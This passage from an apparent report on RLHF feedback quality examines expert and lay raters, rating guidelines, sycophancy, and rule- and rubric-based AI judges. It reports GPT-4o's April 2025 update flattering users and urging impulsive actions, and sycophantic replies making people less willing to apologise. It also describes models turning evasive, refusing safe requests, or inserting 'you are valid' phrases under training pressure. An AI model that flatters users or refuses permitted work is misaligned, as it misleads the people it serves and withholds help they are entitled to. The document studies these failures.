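The public also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. In the full set of replies, the friend endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often. Ben knew that he was choosing the agreeing answer, but the public raters often could not identify it. Some sycophantic ratings may therefore be verification failures that no note about the facts would fix. However, endorsement is sometimes appropriate, and the trained annotators did not say which replies they preferred, so we don't know whether their ratings would have produced a less sycophantic model.

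Expertise can also reverse a preference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed pairs of short literary excerpts to 28 writers from leading US writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers. One excerpt in each pair was by a trained writer and the other by an AI model, both imitating a famous author. When the model worked from instructions and examples, the published odds imply that the trained writers judged its excerpt better written about 27 per cent of the time and the general readers about 57 per cent. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's books, both groups favoured the AI, the trained writers 58 per cent of the time and the general readers 70 per cent.

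Experts agreed with one another more than other raters did in both studies. The table shows kappa or a closely related measure.

| What raters judged | Experts | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| How much a reply comforts the user | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| How much it offers another view of events | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| How much it takes the user's side | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Writing quality, AI given instructions | 0.41 | 0.08 |
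| Writing quality, AI trained on the author's books | 0.67 | 0.12 |

When experts agree, they share a standard, but that standard may be wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a view of ratings as evidence about something independent of the rater, which would make it sensible to choose raters for their expertise. This view suits factual questions, such as one about flu, better than matters of taste, such as prose style.

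When one answer is much better, expertise may make no difference to the choice. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' answers about medicines with ChatGPT's. Each preferred the physicians' answers at least 97 per cent of the time. But the beginner reported factual errors in 46 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33 per cent and the expert in 56 per cent. Since the beginner reported more than the advanced evaluator, the differences may reflect the individuals as much as their training. A reward model trained only on their choices would have learned nearly the same thing from each.

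A larger dataset, MultiPref, is suited to comparing experts with ordinary crowdworkers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of MultiPref's roughly 10,500 pairs of answers has ratings from two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports low agreement among MultiPref's raters (a kappa of 0.27), but that figure covers all the raters together, so it doesn't show whether the experts chose differently from the crowdworkers.

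### Physicians and psychiatrists who disagree

The extent to which experts agree limits how reliable their ratings can be. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who judged whether answers were correct agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

Physicians agree less on whether an answer is good. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes about 61,000 physician judgements of whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. They marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree in 65 per cent of cases. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

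Dropping the strictest and most lenient physicians would not help, because differences in overall strictness accounted for just 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades. Better questions might help a little, because physicians disagreed on 28 per cent of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13 per cent where the medical evidence was uncertain, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians graded differently within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

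Psychiatrists in another study disagreed more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability, on a scale similar to kappa, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities and was lowest for how clearly the answer stated the AI's limits. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and gave 92 per cent of answers a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. When that psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave a 2, so their average of 3 represents neither view.

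Feedback training would remove part of this disagreement because it uses comparisons, and a rater who gives almost every answer a 2 expresses almost no preference between them. Comparisons would not remove the psychiatrists' differences over what matters most. One put avoiding harm first, while another worried that a safe but cold answer would drive the user away. If two raters in three prefer the cautious answer, a Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(2), or 0.69, higher than the other answer. Replacing one of those two with a rater who prefers the other answer reverses the sign of that difference. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, but with only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, it is hard to tell whether the cause is philosophy or personal habit.

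### Ninety hours for 92 comparisons

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to get reliable expert ratings where nobody can look up the answer. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to judge 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Because the pairs talked separately, each pair's scores could be checked against the other's.

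Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, and confidence alone did not clearly improve it. Preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion matched the other pair's 68 per cent of the time, but these made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

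The discussions also showed why researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. More often they had different expectations about what would work (23 per cent) or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21 per cent). Discussion can correct a misreading more easily than a difference in how researchers weigh these criteria.

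For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would favour the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. This estimate compares scores from different people, because many pairs combined proposals from different sets and no other researcher had scored both. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 per cent.

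The 77 per cent figure measures agreement with one person's label, so it probably understates how often the researchers are right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.77 when p is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would match only about 87 per cent of the labels, because the rest would be wrong.

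The scoring and discussion sessions took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark. A reward model usually needs many thousands of comparisons. Expert time is a problem even for shorter material. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short criticism of a philosophical position.

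### Tone, length and schools of thought

A pharmacist would seldom make Ana's mistake but could still make Ben's. Hardly any studies seem to have directly tested whether experts are less swayed than other people by a confident tone, by length, or by agreement with their own school of thought.

When law professors chose between answers, Salinas and colleagues found that longer answers won more often, but no other feature of style they measured, including a confident tone, was associated with winning more. The longer answers may have won because they explained more. No lay readers judged the same answers, so we can't say that the professors resisted a confident tone better than their students would have.

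In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers were more sensitive to style than general readers. They tended to reject excerpts that software could identify as AI-written, partly because of clichés, while general readers minded such excerpts much less. Experts may therefore have different surface preferences from other people. A model trained on their ratings might learn to avoid clichés without learning to write more truthfully.

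The psychiatrists' interviews suggest that experts' schools of thought shape their ratings. Cooper and colleagues try to limit this by asking raters whether a criticism succeeds against a particular text, instead of which conclusion is right. A utilitarian, for example, can admit that an objection to utilitarianism is good. In one of their published examples, four raters scored a criticism of approval voting between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1. However, one person supplied almost two thirds of all the ratings, so the dataset is a limited test of whether experts with opposing views would agree.

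A direct test would give experts and non-experts the same pairs of answers, with a note stating the relevant facts. Researchers would vary the length and confidence of the wrong answer without changing its claims, and compare how many in each group switched to it. To test loyalty to a school of thought, they could take one argument and change only which side it supported.

### When the model knows more than the expert

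Experts can judge answers that are better than their own. Salinas and colleagues found that professors whose own answers were rated poorly were about as likely to prefer the AI's answers as those whose answers were rated highly. But the study measured quality by the professors' preferences, so it would not reveal an error that all of them missed.

AI judges now often agree with experts as much as experts agree with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 matched physicians' scores 82 per cent of the time on one set of cases and 91 per cent on another, while physicians matched each other's 77 and 88 per cent of the time. *CQA-Eval* (2025) reports similar results for GPT-4o on the correctness and relevance of clinical answers, but recommends AI judges only as a supplement to experts.

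Such figures don't prove that the AI has better judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that AI judges do well on these measures because they are more consistent than people. A judge that reproduced a mistake common among physicians would also score well. The leading models also disagree. Physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the answers to a set of landmark diagnostic cases an average score of 74 per cent, but GPT-5 gave the same answers 59 per cent. A developer who replaces physicians with an AI judge therefore still has to decide which model to trust.

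Once a model is more accurate than the available experts, their corrections can make it worse. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the expert 13 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 74 per cent of the time, so if the developer always sides with the expert, most corrections will teach the model something false. The expert is then in Ana's position, and the developer does better to treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate, for example by running a test or waiting for a confirmed diagnosis.

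Models have not yet overtaken experts everywhere. On the research proposals in *TASTE*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, well below the researchers' estimated 77 per cent. But no quick test can settle a disagreement about a research proposal, so it may be hard to tell if models do overtake the researchers.

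## Rating guidelines and the choice of whose ratings count

A pharmacist would correct Ana's mistake, but Ben already knows that antibiotics do nothing for flu. Telling him that accuracy matters more than warmth is a cheaper remedy for his mistake. Developers give paid raters written guidelines for this purpose. They also decide whose ratings to use, and some people whose votes train a model never see any guidelines.

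### What developers tell raters

An early example is InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI asked raters to judge whether the model's answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. In the final tests, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They could favour a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful. This exception didn't apply where the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice, so Ben's choice would have broken the rule.

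But when collecting the ratings that trained the model, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the order of priorities differed between training and testing. Under the training instructions, a rater could have defended the agreeing answer about flu by saying that the user had asked for the name of an antibiotic and got one.

The guidelines for the final tests also covered false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, an answer should point out that she didn't, rather than call the matter unclear. Raters who couldn't decide between two flawed answers were to ask which was more likely to harm someone, and to mark a tie if they still couldn't tell. For borderline cases in general, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question again allows personal taste to affect the ratings, since a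 rater like Ben would rather receive the warm answer.

Raters could also ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes the researchers as saying they were "aligning to our preferences". The researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. This selection and coaching makes ratings more consistent, but it also passes on any bias the researchers have.

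Guidelines also affect how hard raters look for errors. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Google told people rating its chatbot Bard that they could rely on what they knew or on a quick web search, and didn't have to do a "rigorous fact check". One of Google's training examples concerned doses of a blood pressure drug. Such an instruction makes verification failures more likely, because it gives someone like Ana little reason to look up whether flu is viral.

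Apple's guidelines are stricter. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page version from January 2025. Raters score each answer on truthfulness, concision and four other qualities before they compare it with another. If they can't verify a claim through a search or common sources, they should not count it as truthful. They should always prefer truthful and safe answers to misleading or harmful ones, however eloquent those are. The rating software blocks the top satisfaction score unless the rater has marked the answer as fully truthful.

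But the software can only compare a rater's scores with one another, so if Ana marks the agreeing answer as truthful, she can give it the top score. The guidelines could also allow Ben's preference. Search Engine Land reports that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better, and Apple, like OpenAI, suggests that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive.

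The rating instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) let raters decline to pick a winner in two cases. They mark a tie when both answers are good and differ only in minor or stylistic ways, so that a mild preference for bullet points, for example, stays out of the data. They mark "both fail" when both answers contain significant errors, so that neither is rewarded for being slightly less wrong. Under these instructions, invented quotations, studies and statistics usually outweigh an answer's other merits, but raters can apply this rule only if they realise the material is invented.

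### How far instructions can change a rating

The antibiotics example illustrates what such rules can achieve. Suppose 100 raters hold the same beliefs as before (50 informed, 39 misinformed and 11 undecided). Five of the informed raters choose the agreeing answer out of taste, and the undecided raters choose the answer with the friendlier tone. The following table shows the effect of two instructions, assuming that raters follow them and the developer discards ties.

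| Instruction | Votes for the false answer | Votes counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 100 | 55% |
| Mark a tie if unsure | 44 | 89 | 49% |
| The same, and put accuracy before warmth | 39 to 44 | 89 | 44–49% |

Even if both instructions work perfectly, 39 votes for the false answer remain. The raters who cast them think they are already putting accuracy first. An instruction to look up every medical claim might change their votes, but it would work by giving them knowledge, and it would take more of their time.

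Real raters don't follow instructions perfectly, and the closest measurement of how well they follow them comes from a driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People can judge a clip by the points scored so far or by how well the vehicle is driving. Suppose the vehicle in one clip makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, while in the other it makes three moves straight towards the goal. The first clip scores −1 and the second −3, but the first leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second, so it finishes four points worse off.

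Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people judge by one standard or the other. Showing them the relevant numbers worked well for both standards, and so did training them to apply the standard. Rewording the question had a smaller and less reliable effect. In a follow-up, people trained on one task had to apply what they had learned to a new one, and the training no longer had any effect for one of the standards. The researchers suspect that this was too tiring.

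These results suggest that a developer should have raters practise on examples instead of just adding a sentence to the guidelines, and should not expect practice on medical questions to carry over to relationship advice. But the players were in a game with known rules and points, and they had no reason to sympathise with the vehicle. Ben has to overcome a liking for kindness, which may be harder to train away.

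Raters also interpret the same words differently. Two raters told to prefer the more "helpful" answer may both follow the instruction and still choose differently, because one takes "helpful" to mean comforting and the other informative. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such differences in interpretation are common for judgements about values, and that developers should check what a rating measures before combining it with others.

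### The case for trying the simple fix first

In an online discussion of sycophancy research, one commenter argued that people who say human feedback fails should first check that the obvious countermeasures don't work. A developer could instruct raters to avoid sycophancy, show them a few good and bad answers, and collect ratings on prompts where the model is likely to be sycophantic. The commenter expected this to remove most of the sycophancy that standard tests measure, because ordinary people can easily spot a model agreeing with an obvious falsehood. On this view, feedback training fails only where raters can't recognise the bad answer even with help from AI.

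The commenter also doubted that raters directly reward sycophancy. A reward model might instead learn to favour whatever sounds like a typical assistant, and typical assistants are agreeable. In that case, clear examples would teach the reward model something that was missing from the data.

A developer who writes excellent guidelines but collects ratings on ordinary prompts may get few votes to which the guidelines apply. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn whether to score an agreeing answer above a correcting one only from comparisons between the two. If a model agrees with a false claim 2 per cent of the time, two random answers will differ in this way in only about 4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent if it agrees half the time.

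The reply is that instructions can't remove a bias that raters don't notice. A rater who is told to mark down flattery has to recognise it first, and members of the public in the study by Chi and colleagues often missed endorsement of the user's side even when asked about it directly. The commenter accepted that raters might miss subtle cases, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the sycophancy that matters is subtle. Good examples and a rule about accuracy are well worth trying for a false claim about flu, but a rater who reads a one-sided account of a quarrel may not know that there is anything to correct.

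### Length, formatting and an assertive tone

Raters may also favour an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or confidently worded. Apple's guidelines address length by having raters score concision separately, marking down repetition and filler but not length that the question calls for. But good formatting counts towards the satisfaction score, so a rater who rewards bullet points may be following the guidelines.

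A developer can also correct for length after collecting the votes, by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + c·d)

Here d is the difference in length and c measures how much raters favour longer answers. The developer estimates c together with the scores, then drops the length term and trains the chat model on r alone. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 65 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.62. If a long answer beats a short one 60 per cent of the time, a score difference of 0.41, its length accounts for more than its whole lead, and its corrected score is 0.21 lower than the short answer's.

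The weakness of this method is that it can penalise useful detail. Long answers are sometimes better because they explain more, and c may include some of that benefit. Showing raters only pairs of answers with similar lengths avoids the problem but excludes many comparisons. Formatting is easier to handle, because a developer can show both answers as plain text.

An assertive tone is harder to control because it can affect the judgement of accuracy itself. Raters who score truthfulness separately may still find fewer errors in an assertive answer. To test for this, a developer could ask one group of raters to count the errors in an assertive version of an answer and another group to count them in a hedged version. If raters find fewer errors in the assertive version, a separate truthfulness score won't solve the problem. Penalising all confident answers would be a poor remedy, because some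 answers should be confident, such as the answer that antibiotics don't work against flu.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who click thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT rate answers without guidelines. They usually judge a single answer to a question they wrote themselves, by whatever standard they like. In April 2025, OpenAI used these clicks as an additional reward signal in an update to its model GPT-4o. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

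OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Their relative weights shape the result, as a simple version with two signals shows:

R = (1 − w)·(main signal) + w·(thumbs signal)

Suppose the agreeing answer scores 1 point lower than the correcting one on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. The agreeing answer then earns the higher total if w exceeds one third. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened when the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

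Besides adding the thumbs signal, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for the update without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy the signal caused. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had given a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

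Before its release, the model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

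OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was not independent evidence, because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, and the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs up. Sycophancy that pleased users in training would also have pleased them in the test.

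Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and it restored the previous version over the next day or so. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training, but neither account contains a promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

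OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company said its main reward signal had held sycophancy in check. The episode therefore suggests that a developer can undo the effect of guidelines for paid raters by adding votes from people who aren't following them. It isn't evidence that the guidelines themselves fail.

### Users who trust the answer that agrees

Long-term satisfaction may not be a safe target either. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their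 own lives with an AI model that was either sycophantic or not.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the source of those replies more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Return visits would normally count as a sign of long-term satisfaction, so a developer who rewarded them could end up rewarding sycophancy again.

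The replies also changed what participants thought of their own conduct. In the real conflicts, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

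An answer can persuade the person who is about to rate it, which is a problem for training on users' ratings. Someone unsure whether their sister deserved to be shouted at may read a reply that says she did, and then sincerely rate it as accurate. In the error formula, the agreeing answer lowers k before the person rates it. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many would have rated them highly even under a guideline that put honesty first.

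Controlling for tone would not have helped much. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote the replies in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one, and found no significant difference in how strongly participants felt they were in the right. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive.

The experiments are limited evidence about training. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas raters usually see two answers side by side, and seeing a critical answer next to a flattering one might make them reconsider. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore measure the difference between endorsement and criticism, and users might mind a tactful correction less.

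### When the author of the prompt is also the rater

If users are poor judges of answers about themselves, a developer could ask other people to rate those answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback training produces more sycophantic reward models and chat models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They reason that raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. The person who wrote a prompt usually shares any misconception in it, while a stranger may not.

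The antibiotics example shows how large the difference could be. Among 100 strangers with the beliefs described earlier, the votes split almost evenly. Suppose instead that all 100 raters had written the false claim themselves, and that the correcting answer persuades 30 of them. The other 70 still believe the claim, so they choose the agreeing answer even if they don't enjoy flattery. A Bradley-Terry model then scores the agreeing answer ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than the correcting one.

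Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit is consistent with it but could not isolate the effect of rating answers to one's own question. Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This confirms that a reward model's preference for agreeing answers matters, but it does not show that prompt authors caused that preference.

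A proper test would have prompt authors and strangers rate the same pairs of answers under the same guidelines, then train a reward model on each group's votes. It should include prompts where the author is right. Otherwise, strangers could appear less sycophantic just because they disagree with everyone more often.

Strangers know less than the question's author about what the question meant and whether the answer was useful. Using strangers also doesn't rule out a taste for kindness, since Ben has one and he didn't write the question about flu. One compromise would be to ask authors whether an answer dealt with their request and ask others whether it was true or fair. Authors' votes could also be used to find bad answers for independent raters to examine, since OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

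### Why agreement among raters can't reveal a shared bias

Developers often check ratings by measuring how often raters agree, but agreement can rise as accuracy falls. Suppose raters choose between a true and a false answer by tossing a coin. Two of them will agree 50 per cent of the time, and half of their votes will be right. Now suppose each rater independently has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the false answer because it sounds kinder. Two raters will then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but only 10 per cent of their votes will be right. Removing raters who contradict themselves won't solve this, because a rater may choose the kinder answer every time.

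Hiring more raters reduces random error but does not reduce a bias that the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that working conditions can cause such a bias, because people who rate distressing material under pressure may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. If a fraction f of ratings come from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f·δ.

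When f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the rise is only 3 percentage points, for example from 50 to 53 per cent. A reward model fitted to those votes scores the validating answer 0.12 higher. If the chat model initially gives both answers equally often, strong training (β = 5, as in the first example of how training amplifies a tilt) raises the validating answer's share to about 65 per cent.

Shared conditions also make the bias harder to measure. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between ratings within a group is ρ, dividing the number of ratings by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. For groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so ratings from 1,000 people are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The average bias remains 3 points, but a developer who treats the 1,000 ratings as independent will be far too confident in the result.

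All of these values are illustrative. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that strain changes preference ratings. They propose auditing for ratings that drift during a session or shift for many raters at once when working conditions or guidelines change. Developers would have to do much of this auditing themselves, because outsiders rarely have records of who rated what and when.

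Outsiders could look for the predicted pattern in finished models. A planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three training stages of the open model Tülu 3 and measure how quickly and how strongly its answers validate the user. If preference training passed on the suspected bias, validation should increase on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral questions. A deliberate decision to make the model more comforting could produce the same pattern, so the study could not show that tired or distressed raters were responsible.

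To catch a bias that raters share, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from those raters. It could include comparisons whose right answer is already known among the ones they rate, with some where the wrong answer is kinder, longer or more assertive. Holding back some ordinary ratings to test the reward model would not work, because those ratings would contain the same bias and the model would score well for reproducing it.

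## Written principles and rubrics applied by AI judges

A developer can write down what makes an answer good and have an AI judge apply those criteria, instead of trying to change raters' tastes. Anyone can read and edit the criteria, whereas it is hard to tell from 100,000 votes what the raters rewarded. Most early results concern harmlessness, meaning whether a model refuses dangerous requests and avoids offensive content. Evidence on sycophancy and factual accuracy came later and is more mixed.

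### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had once asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers. They rewarded evasive ones, so its assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced these harmlessness ratings with short written principles, which they called a constitution. The method works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
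2. The model criticises its answer according to a principle picked at random and then rewrites the answer. It does this four times.
3. The researchers fine-tune a raw model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the better one according to another random principle. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
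5. The researchers train a reward model on the judge's choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

The judge supplies a probability instead of a win or loss. When the researchers let it reason before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. They therefore restricted the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. In a Bradley-Terry model, this means the scores of two answers should differ by at most about 0.41.

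Crowdworkers rated the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness ratings, and the new models were almost never evasive. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. The people whose ratings trained the older models had not been told this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better definition of harmlessness, which human raters could also have applied.

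With too much training on the AI judge's preferences, models also began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

The constitution would not have changed Ben's rating. Bai and colleagues used AI comparisons for harmlessness (about 183,000) but kept human comparisons for helpfulness (about 135,000). Asking which antibiotic to take for flu is an ordinary request for help, so people like Ana and Ben would still have rated the answers.

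### Rules that a judge can check one at a time

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Human raters have the same trouble with vague instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters at OpenAI who favoured answers giving a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

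The researchers broke the desired behaviour into statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". An AI judge estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is:

R = (helpfulness reward) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The weights w are fitted to example answers that the rules rank. If a better answer doesn't outscore a worse one by at least 1 point, the fitting procedure adds the shortfall to a penalty, which it reduces by adjusting the weights. For example, if the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.5, the procedure adds 0.5 to the penalty. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the judge's instructions.

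Researchers on the team then compared three models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The last column combines the other two.

| Rewards used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| The same, plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

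The rules achieved most of the safety without the unnecessary refusals, though they let through some unsafe answers that the human ratings had eliminated. The human ratings had caused even more refusals in the first attempt, when the model refused every safe request in the test because too few comparisons showed raters marking down a needless refusal. Rules avoid this problem because the judge applies them to whatever answers the model produces during training.

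The judge has to be capable enough to apply the rules. On the hand-labelled answers, the smallest judge was right 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent, even though the statements were simple. Mu and colleagues recommend using the method for behaviour that is easy to judge and human ratings for the rest. They also warn that the method could magnify the judge's biases.

In both of these methods, the chat model is never shown the rules and has to infer them from its rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the model the text of the rules. OpenAI gives the relevant safety rules to a model that reasons before answering, and collects reasoning that refers to them. A judge given the same rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules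 without being shown them. Finally, the same judge provides rewards for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Others have since used a stronger model to write the reasoning that a weaker one is trained on. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teachers tended to produce safer examples. These results concern safety rules, not sycophancy or accuracy. A developer could add a rule about correcting users' false claims, but the model would still have to recognise that a claim was false.

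### Rubrics written for one question

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had AI models write 7 to 20 grading criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In the simplest version, an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

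An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The rubrics in the table use the single-score version.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
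|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but so did access to a reference answer. The results call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests, so a model that learned to write answers it scores highly would have gained in both. But rubric training also improved scores on GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions have known answers, by up to 7 per cent relative to training on a judge's plain scores, so at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on which answers the judge favours.

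A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response contains correct information", did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a question requires and the mistakes models commonly make on it.

### A judge still has to know the truth

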